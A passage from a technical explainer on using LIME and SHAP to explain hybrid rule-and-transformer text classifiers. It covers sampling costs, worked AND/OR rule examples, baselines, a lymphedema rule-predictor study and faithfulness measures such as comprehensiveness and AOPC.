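LIME and SHAP use almost all their computing time to run the classifier on altered copies of the text. The counts below are for one explanation of one class, with one copy for each set of removed units.

| Method | Calls for M units | Calls for 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 2^M | about 1.3 × 10^30 |
| Kernel SHAP, default | 2M + 2,048 | 2,248 |
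| Partition explainer, exact, balanced tree | grows with M² | in the order of 10,000 |
| SHAP on text, default | 500 | 500 |
| LIME, default | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The SHAP documentation reports the quadratic growth, and *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the defaults of 500 and 5,000. If SHAP replaces missing features with values from a set of other examples, it also has to average over those examples, so with 50 examples each evaluation takes 50 classifier calls.

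Explaining 10,000 reports, about a month's supply for ASRS, would take 50 million classifier calls with LIME and 5 million with SHAP. If a fine-tuned transformer processes 1,000 texts a second, LIME would take 14 hours and SHAP 1.4 hours. For a small classifier, computing time hardly matters. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

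Rawal and colleagues argue that such costs can be prohibitive for a commercial language model because the builder pays for each call. If the model returns only "yes" or "no", most altered copies also get the same answer and provide little information. Their alternative trains one additive model on existing predictions for a whole dataset and needs no extra calls. However, it shows which features help someone predict the system's output, rather than how the output changes when a feature is removed.

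Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, reduce the computation in another way. They calculate v from the transformer's attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others, and from how sensitive the output is to those weights. The program then doesn't have to run the model on every combination of tokens. They note that the resulting Shapley values explain the model only as well as this substitute for v approximates it.

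### A rule on its own

A rule is a useful test for an explanation method because its logic is known exactly. Compare the rule "smoke AND cockpit" with the rule "smoke OR cockpit":

| Words present | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| only "smoke" | 0 | 1 |
| only "cockpit" | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

With the AND rule, the word added second raises the output from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit, while with the OR rule the word added first does. SHAP averages over the two orders, so it gives each word 0.5 under both rules. Yet deleting "cockpit" from the full report changes the AND rule's output to 0 and leaves the OR rule's output at 1. An analyst can't tell from the 0.5 score whether deleting the word would change the output.

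More samples would not help, because the result follows from the properties of Shapley values. Eggen and colleagues list symmetry as one of the classical properties, meaning that two contributors that always add the same amount get the same score. The scores must also sum to the total change, which is 1 for both rules. Each word therefore gets 0.5 under any rule that treats two words alike and goes from 0 to 1.

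LIME with four equally weighted copies gives 0.5 and 0.5 as well. Only the intercept differs:

AND rule: −0.25 + 0.5 × smoke + 0.5 × cockpit

OR rule: 0.25 + 0.5 × smoke + 0.5 × cockpit

The AND formula predicts 0.75 for the full report and 0.25 for a report with one of the words. The OR formula predicts 1.25 and 0.75. Neither formula matches its rule on any row of the table, and both have an R² of 0.67. LIME usually lists only the words and their weights, without the intercept. A builder can distinguish the rules by also deleting each word separately, which takes one extra call per word.

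### Longer rules

For an AND rule with k words, SHAP gives each word a value of 1/k. The rule is satisfied only when the last of its k words is added, and each word is last in 1/k of the possible orders.

LIME's coefficients shrink faster. If all 2^k combinations of the rule's words have equal weight, the rule fires on only one of them. Each word is present in half of the combinations, or 2^(k−1), including the one on which the rule fires. The average output is therefore 1/2^(k−1) with the word and 0 without it:

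coefficient = 1 / 2^(k−1)

The fit also gets worse. The rule outputs 1 with probability 1/2^k, so the variance of its output is:

total variance = (1/2^k) × (1 − 1/2^k) = (2^k − 1) / 4^k

A word that is present half the time has a variance of 1/4. The words vary independently, so the linear model reproduces:

explained variance = k × (1/2^(k−1))² × 1/4 = k / 4^k

R² is the second quantity divided by the first:

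R² = k / (2^k − 1)

R² is 0.67 for a two-word rule, 0.43 for three words and 0.27 for four. A builder who followed ELI5's advice might therefore reject the explanation of a four-word rule, even though the explanation gives the four correct words equal scores and every other word zero. The low R² does correctly show that the scores can't be added up to predict what the rule will do.

### What LIME's own sampling changes

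LIME samples some combinations of words more often than others, even before it applies the closeness weights. It first picks how many words to delete, with every number from 1 to d equally likely, so many copies have only a few deletions. In a long text, the chance that all k of a rule's words survive is about 1/(k + 1), rather than the 1/2^k it would be if every combination were equally likely. A four-word rule therefore fires on about a fifth of the copies rather than a sixteenth.

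Mardaoui and Garreau derived formulas for the coefficients that LIME approaches as the number of copies grows. Let α_p be the average over all copies of the closeness weight, counting a copy as zero if any of p chosen words is missing. For an AND rule of k words in a long text, their formulas reduce to:

coefficient = (α_k − α_(k+1)) / (α₁ − α₂)

With a very wide kernel, all copies have almost the same weight, so α_p is about 1/(p + 1) and the coefficient is 6 / ((k + 1)(k + 2)). The default width gives larger values. The table compares the score per word under each scheme.

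| Words in the AND rule | SHAP | LIME, equal combinations | LIME's sampling, wide kernel | LIME's sampling, default kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

At LIME's default kernel width, the scores for "smoke" and "cockpit" under the rule "smoke AND cockpit" add up to 1.26, although the rule's output can rise by at most 1, so a LIME score can't be read as a share of the prediction. The ranking is still right, because words outside the rule get coefficients close to zero, as Mardaoui and Garreau show.

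They also show that LIME is linear, meaning that the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. This makes the OR rule's coefficients easy to calculate, because its output equals "smoke" plus "cockpit" minus the output of the AND rule. A one-word rule has a coefficient of exactly 1, so each word in the OR rule gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 with a wide kernel and about 1 − 0.63 = 0.37 with the default one. The default kernel therefore separates the two rules in a long text, because its weights favour copies with few deletions, where deleting one word changes the output of AND but not of OR. An analyst who doesn't know the rule still can't tell which one it is from a single score.

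Mardaoui and Garreau tested a rule that fires if a review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". The wide-kernel formula for LIME gives 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for "food" and 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 for each of the other two words. The Shapley values are 0.67 and 0.17. Both methods sensibly rank "food" first, since it can make the rule fire by itself. In 100 runs of LIME with default settings on a review with 35 different words, the coefficients closely matched the exact formulas.

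Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width, which can change the sign of a coefficient. In one experiment, the coefficient of "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. Their proof that LIME converges to a fixed answer requires a number of copies that grows with e^(10/ν²), where ν is the width. At the default width this factor is e^160, so the evidence that 5,000 copies are enough comes from their experiments. Their analysis also omits the step that limits the explanation to a few words, which can change the remaining coefficients.

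They studied rules, small decision trees and linear models. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) extended the theory to a network with a single attention layer, which is still far simpler than BERT. The paper also compared several explanation methods on one review. All of them gave "questionable" high importance, but only LIME and one gradient-based method marked it as negative. The two methods based on attention weights ranked "popular" highest. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a word counts for or against a class.

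### The unit and the baseline

An explanation is only repeatable if its author reports the settings. The two libraries already differ in their usual choices for text:

| Choice | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Word, with all its occurrences together | Token |
| Baseline | Deletion | Mask token, or "…" if the tokenizer has none |
| Output explained | Probability | Whatever the supplied function returns |
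| Class explained | Class number 1 | Every class the function returns |
| Calls | 5,000 | 500 |

Shapley values for a word depend on whether the explainer masks tokens or whole words. Suppose a rule requires both "smoke" and "decompression", and the tokenizer splits "decompression" into three tokens. Masking any of the three stops the rule from matching, so the rule effectively requires four tokens. Each token gets a Shapley value of 0.25, which gives "decompression" a total of 0.75 and "smoke" 0.25. If whole words are masked instead, each word gets 0.5. A partition tree that separates "smoke" from the three "decompression" tokens also gives each word 0.5.

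Repeated words have the opposite effect. If a report mentions "smoke" twice and "cockpit" once, the AND rule needs only one mention of "smoke". Treating each mention as its own unit gives "cockpit" a Shapley value of 0.67 and each "smoke" 0.17. LIME avoids this by deleting all mentions of a word together, but then it can't distinguish "no smoke in the cabin" from "smoke in the cockpit" within the same report. Its documentation recommends treating each position separately if the classifier uses word order, as transformers do. The builder can define a phrase such as "flight deck" as a single unit.

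Using deletion as a baseline can create phrases that were never in the text. A rule that matches the phrase "flight deck" doesn't fire on "the flight crew checked the upper deck", but deleting the four words between "flight" and "deck" makes it fire. LIME then gives positive scores to "flight" and "deck" and negative scores to the words between them. Replacing the deleted words with mask tokens would prevent the match.

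Masks cause other problems with a transformer. BERT learned to predict masked words during pre-training, so it may partly infer a masked "cockpit" from the rest of the sentence. Suppose masking changes the invented scores to 0.3 with neither word, 0.3 with "cockpit" alone and 0.8 with "smoke" alone, while the full report still scores 0.9. The Shapley values become 0.55 for "smoke" and 0.05 for "cockpit", compared with 0.6 and 0.2 under deletion, and the base value rises from 0.1 to 0.3. SHAP can replace a run of masked tokens with a single mask, so its base value may be the classifier's score for a text containing only one mask token.

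A rule feature, such as a flag given to a learned classifier, needs a different baseline, because a number can't be deleted. The usual choice is values from other examples. For a linear model, Lundberg and Lee give the formula:

φ = weight × (value − average value)

If a flag has a weight of 1.5 and the rule fires on 1% of the other examples, the flag's score is 1.5 × (1 − 0.01) = 1.485 when the rule fires and −0.015 when it doesn't. With a baseline of zero, the scores would be 1.5 and 0, so a rule that didn't fire couldn't appear in the explanation.

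### The output and the class

A builder can explain the probability or the logit. LIME's text explainer takes probabilities. SHAP's transformer example, *Using custom functions and tokenizers*, converts probabilities to logits first, and the version of LIME in the Interpreto library also uses logits by default. The four aviation scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 correspond to logits of −2.2, −1.4, 0.4 and 2.2. In logits, the Shapley values are 3.1 for "smoke" and 1.3 for "cockpit", a ratio of 2.4 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 in probabilities.

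Explanations of logits and probabilities differ most when the classifier is very confident. If deleting a word lowers the probability from 0.999 to 0.993, that is a change of only 0.006, but the logit falls from 6.9 to 5.0. Logits are better for finding what the transformer responds to, and probabilities for finding what could change a decision. If a rule outputs exactly 0 or 1, only probabilities can be used, because the logits are infinite.

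Each class has its own explanation. LIME explains class 1 by default, so if a builder numbers "urgent" as 0 and "not urgent" as 1, every sign will be the reverse of what an analyst expects. With three or more competing classes, a word can also lower one class's probability by raising another's logit. Suppose a food classifier gives "halal", "non-halal" and "doubtful" the same logit of 1, so each has a probability of 1/3. If adding a word raises only the "non-halal" logit, to 3, the probability of "doubtful" falls to 0.11. The word then counts against "doubtful" in an explanation of probabilities but has no effect in an explanation of logits. The ASRS labels don't compete because each has its own sigmoid.

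### Samples and seeds

Sampling adds random error, which is largest for rules with several words. Interpreto's LIME makes 100 altered copies of the text by default and changes each word with a probability of 0.5. If a report has 20 different words and a rule needs four of them, the rule would fire on about six of the 100 copies. If the copies have equal weight, the true coefficient of each rule word is 0.125, with a standard error of about 0.05. The other 16 words have a true coefficient of 0 but a similar error, so one of them will often outrank a word from the rule. With 5,000 copies, the standard error falls to 0.006 and the ranking is reliable.

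*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the sources of uncertainty in fitting LIME. The software draws different copies on each run unless the user sets a random seed. ferret, a library that includes SHAP's partition explainer, sets the seed to 42 by default. A fixed seed makes a run repeatable, but it also repeats the sampling error. To see how large that error is, the builder has to run the explanation with several seeds and report how much each word's score varies. If the ranking changes between runs, using more copies may stabilize it, but this requires more classifier calls.

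## Explaining the whole hybrid system

LIME and SHAP explain whatever function the builder gives them. In a hybrid, that function can be the rule, the transformer or the combined output, and each gives different word scores for the same report, so the builder has to decide which one to explain before choosing any other setting.

### The function to explain

In the aviation example, the rule outputs 1 if a report contains both "smoke" and "cockpit". To compute SHAP values for the rule alone, we also need an output for when it doesn't fire, and the natural choice is 0. The override outputs 1 when the rule fires and the transformer's score otherwise. The vote averages the rule's output and the transformer's score with equal weights.

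| Words present | Rule | Transformer | Override | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| only "cockpit" | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| only "smoke" | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| both | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |
| **SHAP value of "smoke"** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| **SHAP value of "cockpit"** | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Under the override, "smoke" raises the score from 0.1 to 0.6 if it is added first and from 0.2 to 1 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is (0.5 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.65. All four columns are correct, but they measure different things.

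Shapley values are linear, so the vote's values are the averages of the rule's and the transformer's. According to *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020), if a system's output is a weighted sum of several models, its attributions are the same weighted sum of the models' separate attributions. A builder who changes the rule's weight to 0.3 can calculate the new value for "smoke" as 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57, without running the classifier again. LIME is also linear, so the same shortcut works for it, apart from sampling noise.

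The shortcut works only if the weights are fixed. If the vote leaves out a rule that doesn't fire, the report with only "smoke" keeps its 0.6, and the SHAP values become 0.625 and 0.225.

The override's values are also misleading because they understate the rule's role. The rule alone decided the output, yet adding it to the transformer raises the total attribution only from 0.8 to 0.9. If either word is deleted, the rule doesn't fire, and the transformer scores the shortened report as it would without the rule. The rule therefore changes only the bottom row of outputs, from 0.9 to 1, and SHAP splits that 0.1 equally between the two words. A rule adds less to the explanation when the transformer already agrees with it confidently.

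Words outside the rule can also get credit for a decision they didn't affect. Suppose the report also contains "diverted", which always adds 0.05 to the transformer's score. Deleting it from the full report leaves the output at 1, because the rule still fires. But in two thirds of the possible orders, "diverted" comes before at least one of the rule's words and raises the transformer's score, so SHAP gives it 0.033.

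The result changes again if the builder explains the decision instead of the score. At a threshold of 0.5, the override marks every report with "smoke" as urgent. "Smoke" therefore gets a SHAP value of 1 and "cockpit" gets 0, although the rule that decided the output requires both words. Under the vote, only the report with both words passes the threshold, so each word gets 0.5. The averaging shortcut fails because a threshold isn't linear.

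A builder looking for errors can explain the model's loss rather than its output. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, tried this on a model that predicts deaths from health surveys. They converted body weight from kilograms to pounds in part of the test data. The change was hard to spot in explanations of the output, but it was visible in explanations of the loss for people who had died. It wasn't clear for survivors, because the model treated a higher weight as protective and so became more confident in its correct predictions.

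In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. The first item is the model and the exact output that the scores explain, and the second is what counts as a feature. They also recommend checking these two items before concluding that two methods disagree. If LIME explains the transformer and SHAP explains the override, different scores for "cockpit" are expected.

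### Rule traces and transformer attributions

The best explanation usually depends on which part of the system produced the output:

```
Which part produced the output?
 ├─ a rule           →  the rule trace
 ├─ the transformer  →  attributions of the transformer's score
 └─ both, fused      →  1. credit for each rule feature and for the text
                        2. credit for the words behind each of them
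```

If the rule overrides the transformer, the trace for the report with both words could read: "The rule *smoke AND cockpit* fired and set the score to 1. The transformer alone would have given 0.9." The first sentence is exact and needs no sampling. The second takes one call to the transformer and shows the analyst that the rule and the transformer agree. The trace should also mark where each word matched, so that the analyst can see whether the report's sentence denies that there was smoke.

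When rules override the classifier, the share of outputs that can be traced to a rule equals the rules' coverage. *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018) describes a method that learns rules while balancing this share against accuracy and the rules' complexity. At extreme settings, the method sends every input to the rules or every input to the black box. At settings in between, users get two kinds of explanation, and the display should label each one.

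Running an explanation method on a rule the builder can already read adds nothing and can introduce errors. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) tested LIME and Anchors on simple word rules. LIME found the words the rules used. Anchors, which produces rules as explanations, gave results that depended on how often a word occurred, although the rules only tested whether it was present.

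When the transformer decides, the builder should normally explain the transformer alone. Suppose the aviation rule has an exception for reports containing "no", and a report says "no smoke in the cockpit". The rule doesn't fire, so the transformer decides. But if the builder runs LIME on the whole system, the rule fires on every copy that loses "no" and keeps "smoke" and "cockpit". "No" then gets a large negative score, partly because of a rule that played no part in the original decision. That result would help an analyst who wants to know what kept the report out of the urgent queue, but it doesn't explain the transformer's score.

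The other designs need small changes to this procedure:

- If a veto removes a class, the trace explains the exclusion, and the transformer's attributions explain the class that remains.
- If the system consults the rules only when the transformer is unsure, the trace should include the confidence that sent the text to the rules.
- If the rules only helped to train the transformer, there is no trace, because no rule ran on the new text. A list of rules that happen to match would look like a trace but explain nothing about the output.

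Rules that test predicted labels need an explanation in two steps. For example, a rule might raise the score for *emergency landing* to at least the score for *engine failure*. In one report, "flameout" raises the transformer's score for *engine failure* from 0.1 to 0.8 and leaves its score for *emergency landing* at 0.3. The rule then raises *emergency landing* to 0.8. SHAP gives "flameout" a value of 0.5 for the system's *emergency landing* output and 0 for the transformer's. A clearer explanation first uses the trace to show that the score came from *engine failure*, then gives the transformer's attributions for *engine failure*, where "flameout" gets 0.7.

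SHAP can't provide that link between the labels. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua et al., 2026) proves that any method with the standard properties of Shapley values must explain each output separately, so a joint explanation of both labels would have to give up at least one of those properties.

### Rule features and words

A trace can't fully explain a system that passes its rule features to a learned classifier. In the earlier example of this design, the classifier adds 1.5 to the transformer's logit when the rule fires, so the report with both words goes from 2.2 to 3.7. An empty report has a logit of −2.2. The explanation therefore has to account for a difference of 5.9, which it can do at two levels:

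| | Through the transformer | Through the rule feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "smoke" | 3.1 | 0.75 | 3.85 |
| "cockpit" | 1.3 | 0.75 | 2.05 |
| Total | 4.4 | 1.5 | 5.9 |

The bottom row is the upper level and shows how much the rule feature added to what the transformer supplied. The right-hand column is the lower level and gives the total for each word. An analyst needs the bottom row to tell that a rule was involved and the right-hand column to tell which words mattered.

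These numbers are right only if the program recomputes the rule feature for every altered copy. If it computes the feature once and leaves it at 1, the classifier still adds 1.5 to the score of copies that contain neither word. The base value rises from −2.2 to −0.7, and "smoke" and "cockpit" get 3.1 and 1.3, the same values they would get without the rule. The rule's contribution is now part of the base value, which many displays leave out.

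To avoid this, the builder should give LIME or SHAP a function that takes the raw text and runs the rules on it. Mardaoui and Garreau's analysis of LIME assumes this kind of function. Their classifiers use word weights that depend on the whole document, so deleting one word changes the weights of the others, and the program recalculates them for each altered copy of the text. Fauzan and colleagues did not do this, so their food classifier received altered ingredient lists together with rule features from the original lists.

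Wang and colleagues describe the choice of level as drawing an "explanation boundary" around the part of the system that counts as the model. In their example, the season affects rain and the use of a sprinkler, which affect whether the pavement is wet and therefore slippery. When the model takes all of these as inputs but directly uses only the last ones, the season gets no credit if the boundary excludes the links between the inputs, but can get all the credit if the boundary includes them. Shapley Flow gives credit to the links, much as the table above separates the two routes from "smoke" to the output. It needs a graph of which variables depend on which. This graph is hard to establish for most data but easy for rule features, because the builder wrote the rules that compute them from the words.

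The table is simple to calculate because the example adds the two logits. With a more complex final classifier, such as a random forest, the builder can pass the credit backwards in stages. Chen and colleagues do this for chains of linear models, trees and neural networks. For one baseline, the calculation is:

credit for a word = credit for the rule feature × (word's contribution to the feature ÷ change in the feature)

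In the example, "smoke" contributes 0.5 to a flag that changes from 0 to 1, so it gets 1.5 × 0.5 / 1 = 0.75. The program adds up the credit from all routes and averages it over many baselines. Chen and colleagues found their method about ten times faster than model-agnostic methods. It also lets each organisation in a chain explain its own model without sharing it, which would help if a vendor owned the rule engine. The credits still add up to the correct total, but when several stages are nonlinear, a word's credit can differ from its SHAP value for the complete system.

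The choice of baseline can reduce a rule's credit at the upper level to zero. Chen and colleagues explained a mortality prediction for a 74-year-old man, first relative to the general population and then relative to other older men. His sex had a large effect in the first explanation and none in the second. Similarly, if an analyst compares a smoke report only with other reports on which the smoke rule fired, the flag gets no credit because it is 1 in all of them. That comparison is useful for deciding which smoke report to read first, but not for showing whether the rule matters.

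### The lymphedema study

*Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* (Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues, 2026) applies SHAP and LIME to a predictor made entirely of rules. The predictor determines whether a patient is likely to develop arm lymphedema (swelling) after radiotherapy for breast cancer. A program extracted its 207 rules from an ensemble of 30 neural networks. The rules have 3.5 conditions on average and use 79 attributes, such as body mass index (BMI) and the number of lymph nodes removed.

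Each rule that fires adds its confidence, estimated from the training data, to the class it predicts:

score for a class = confidence of the fired rules for that class ÷ confidence of all fired rules

Suppose three rules with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 fire, and all predict lymphedema. The score is 2.4 / 2.4 = 1. If changing an attribute stops one or two of them from firing, the score is still 1. If all three stop and no other rule fires, the score drops to 0.5. Changing one attribute therefore often has no effect on the score, even if that attribute appears in a rule that fired.

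A linear model can't reproduce such jumps well. Over 3,670 cases, LIME's linear fit had an average R² of 0.560, and its prediction for the patient in question was off by 0.187 on average. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, had shown that LIME can give misleading scores for models that divide the inputs into separate regions, as numerical rules do. They studied LIME's default settings, which sort continuous values into bins, whereas Umbrico and colleagues turned binning off.

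LIME was fairly stable when repeated with other random seeds. Two runs for the same patient typically shared about eight of their ten highest-ranked attributes. LIME was stable partly because it gave almost every patient the same explanation. BMI, the number of lymph nodes removed, and two flags for missing information were among its top five attributes for more than 99% of the patients.

SHAP's explanations varied more between patients but also between runs. Each run compared the patient with a different background sample of 30 other patients. The average overlap between two top-ten lists, measured as shared attributes divided by all distinct attributes on either list, was 0.433, which means about six of the ten attributes were the same. Some of this variation may be sampling error, because each run used 300 samples, while Kernel SHAP's default for 79 attributes would be 2,206.

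Umbrico and colleagues also tested whether highly ranked attributes affected the output. They replaced the top attribute with its value from another patient, then the top two, and so on up to ten, and averaged the fall in the predicted class's score. "Rule counts" ranks attributes by how often they appear in the fired rules. "Weighted counts," the method Umbrico and colleagues propose, gives more weight to rules that cover many patients and to attributes that appear in many of the fired rules.

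| Ranking | Average fall in score | Replacements that changed the class | Correlation with the effects of single attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.378 | 35.0% | 0.336 |
| Rule counts | 0.299 | 27.8% | 0.169 |
| Weighted counts | 0.259 | 24.4% | 0.153 |
| LIME | 0.225 | 20.7% | 0.251 |
| Random order | 0.039 | 3.9% | none |

SHAP's lead is unsurprising, because it also calculates its scores by replacing attributes with values from other patients. Rule counts beat LIME on the first two measures even though they need no altered copies, and they are the same on every run. LIME better estimated the effect of changing only one attribute, which rule counts can't reflect if several rules support the same class.

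These scores describe the predictor, not the disease. The predictor classified 1,044 of the 3,670 patients as positive, but only 259 of the 4,177 patients in the full dataset developed lymphedema. At least three quarters of the positive predictions were therefore wrong. SHAP ranks the attributes behind a prediction in the same way whether or not the prediction is correct.

The study also included a survey of 29 people, some of them AI experts. They saw the predictions for four realistic patient profiles in three formats and rated each format from 1 to 5:

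| Format | Interpretability | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rules | 2.06 | 2.46 |
| Radar chart of factors | 3.45 | 3.33 |
| List of factors with percentages | 3.85 | 3.82 |

The raw rules got the lowest ratings on both measures, and AI experts' ratings did not differ significantly from the others'. This suggests that showing users an unedited rule trace is risky. If seven rules with an average of 3.5 conditions each fire, the reader has to read about 25 conditions. The chart and the list also combined the 79 attributes into 29 clinical factors, so it is unclear from the ratings whether the grouping, the weighting or the layout helped. Participants did not rate any SHAP or LIME explanations.

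The preferred format also leaves out important information. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval* (Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, gives an example for a patient with a predicted risk of 27%. It lists 12 factors with weights ranging from 100% for the number of lymph nodes involved to 55% for menopausal status. The weights add up to 908%, so they aren't shares of the risk. They also have no sign, so the list doesn't show whether "Never smoker", with a weight of 77%, raised or lowered the risk.

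That earlier version reports the same test statistics for the survey, but its model had 301 rules and a different weighting formula. The participants therefore probably rated explanations from the older system, not the one Umbrico and colleagues later tested with SHAP and LIME.

The predictor used a table of clinical data and had no transformer, so the figures don't apply to text hybrids. Overlapping rules are still a problem in text classifiers, because several rules can support the same class, and deleting a word that one of them relies on may then change nothing. Rule counts are also usable in text hybrids, since any system that keeps a trace can calculate them with very little computation, but they would cover only the rules' part of the decision. A builder could display the trace in plain language with related conditions grouped together, and make the exact rules available to anyone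 who wants to check them.

### Keywords, LIME and SHAP together

Some systems give the user several kinds of evidence at once. For example, *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* combines keywords, LIME and SHAP in a system that classifies diplomatic cables. The developers rejected gradient-based methods because the system runs the same BERT network on two parts of each document, and standard tools would mix up the two runs. LIME and SHAP avoid this problem because they are model-agnostic, which also makes them convenient for hybrids.

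The highlighted keywords are easy to mistake for a rule trace. The classifier does include a component that scores words by how much more typical they are of sensitive documents, but it affects the result only when it disagrees with the transformers on a document of more than 512 tokens. A small language model then settles the disagreement. This happened for 289 of 16,000 documents (1.8%). For the rest, a highlighted keyword means that the word is typical of sensitive documents, not that the system used it.

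The transformers receive only the first 256 and the last 256 tokens of a long cable, so a keyword in the middle never reaches them. If LIME deletes words from the beginning, later text moves up into the first 256 tokens, and the classifier's score changes partly because of words that were not in its original input. Replacing the deleted words with mask tokens would keep the rest of the text in place.

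The written summary for the reviewer should name the source of each item. A reviewer who reads that a cable is sensitive because it mentions a certain word needs to know whether that reason comes from the keyword list, LIME or SHAP. The developers demonstrated the explanations on only ten documents because each explanation takes hundreds of classifier runs. They have not measured whether the explanations match the classifier's behaviour or help reviewers, and they advise treating the explanations as diagnostic aids.

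## Measuring whether an explanation is faithful

The most common test of an explanation removes the words it ranks highest and records how far the classifier's score falls. If an explanation ranks "smoke" first for an aviation report but removing the word barely changes the score, either the ranking is wrong or other words support the same prediction. The test needs only a classifier and a ranking, so researchers can use it to compare SHAP and LIME with methods based on attention weights or on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token's numerical representation.

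### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, define two measures. If m is the classifier's score for the class it predicted, x is the full text, and r is the set of top-ranked words:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness is good, because it means that the score depended on the removed words. Low sufficiency is good, because it means that those words are enough to reproduce the score. In the aviation example, the override outputs 1 for a report with both words, 0.6 with only "smoke" and 0.2 with only "cockpit". If an explanation ranks "smoke" first:

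comprehensiveness = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

sufficiency = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4

The same top word gets very different results for other functions:

| Function | Comprehensiveness of "smoke" | Sufficiency of "smoke" |
|---|---|---|
| Override | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Transformer alone | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Rule "smoke AND cockpit" | 1 | 1 |
| Rule "smoke OR cockpit" | 0 | 0 |

SHAP gives "smoke" 0.5 under both rules, but its comprehensiveness under the OR rule is 0 because "cockpit" alone is enough to satisfy the rule. Low comprehensiveness can therefore mean that the text contains several sufficient reasons, rather than that the explanation is wrong. The measures are useful for comparing explanations of the same function on the same texts, but not as absolute scores.

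The result also depends on how many words the test removes. DeYoung and colleagues avoid choosing one number by removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and averaging the falls. They call this average the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. It includes a first step in which nothing is removed, so there are six terms. Suppose a report scores 0.9, and the five removals lower its score to 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1:

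AOPC = (0 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8) / 6 ≈ 0.47

Because the first term is always 0, even a perfect ranking can't score above 0.75 on this report. Other researchers use different steps, so their AOPC figures are not comparable with these.

### Random and bottom-ranked words

Removing any word from a text can lower its score, so the test needs a control that removes the same number of words at random. In the two-word aviation report, a random choice picks "smoke" half the time and has an average comprehensiveness of (0.8 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.6. The explanation's 0.8 is only 0.2 higher.

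DeYoung and colleagues include a random control, averaged over ten runs. Their classifier passed BERT's output to an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in sequence. The results below are for comprehensiveness, measured as AOPC.

| Task | LIME | Gradients | Attention | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.187 | 0.142 | 0.129 | 0.058 |
| Fact checking | 0.212 | 0.059 | 0.037 | 0.034 |
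| Reading comprehension | 0.213 | 0.077 | 0.036 | 0.029 |
| Commonsense questions | 0.223 | 0.124 | 0.080 | 0.072 |
| Inference between two sentences | 0.437 | 0.180 | 0.105 | 0.081 |

The last column shows that attention on sentence pairs and gradients on fact checking beat a random order by nearly the same amount (0.024 and 0.025), even though their scores were 0.105 and 0.059. On sentence pairs, attention also had a worse sufficiency (0.583) than random words (0.487).

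A second control removes the lowest-ranked words. These should be the words with scores closest to zero, because words with large negative scores do affect the output. If removing the bottom 20% lowers the classifier's score as much as removing the top 20%, the ranking contains no useful information, even if both drops are large.

### Texts the classifier was never trained on

The main objection to removal tests is that they use unnatural texts. A transformer fine-tuned on complete reports was not trained on reports missing a fifth of their words, so its score may fall because the text is strange rather than because the missing words mattered. Rawal and colleagues argue that a model could respond to unrealistic inputs in any way, which would make feature scores based on those inputs arbitrary.

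A text without words isn't neutral either. *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (Zhou, Saha and colleagues, 2026) examines a transformer that judges whether the methods of a medical study are rigorous. Given only padding tokens, the transformer assigned "rigorous" a probability of 11.7%, although 41.5% of the studies in the sample were rigorous. If masking has a similar effect, a study that starts at 90% will fall to about 12% once every word is masked, regardless of the order.

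The random control partly corrects for this, since removing random words also makes a text strange. But an explanation's top words may be mostly nouns and verbs, while a random draw includes many words like "the", whose removal damages a sentence less. A stricter control would draw random words of the same parts of speech as the top words.

SHAP and LIME also have an unfair advantage, because they calculate their scores from the same kind of removal that the test uses. If a transformer reacts oddly to mask tokens, SHAP values computed with masks will reflect that reaction, and a test that uses masks will score them higher for it. SHAP had this advantage in the lymphedema study. A fairer test would remove words differently from the explanation method, for example by deleting them if SHAP had masked them.

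### Training an explainer on the test

The advantage is greatest when a method is trained on the measure itself. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, list ten measures of faithfulness and note that different ones often conflict. Six of the ten use only the order of the features. The other four also check the size of the scores, by removing many different sets of words and calculating:

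correlation between (sum of the removed words' scores) and (change in the output)

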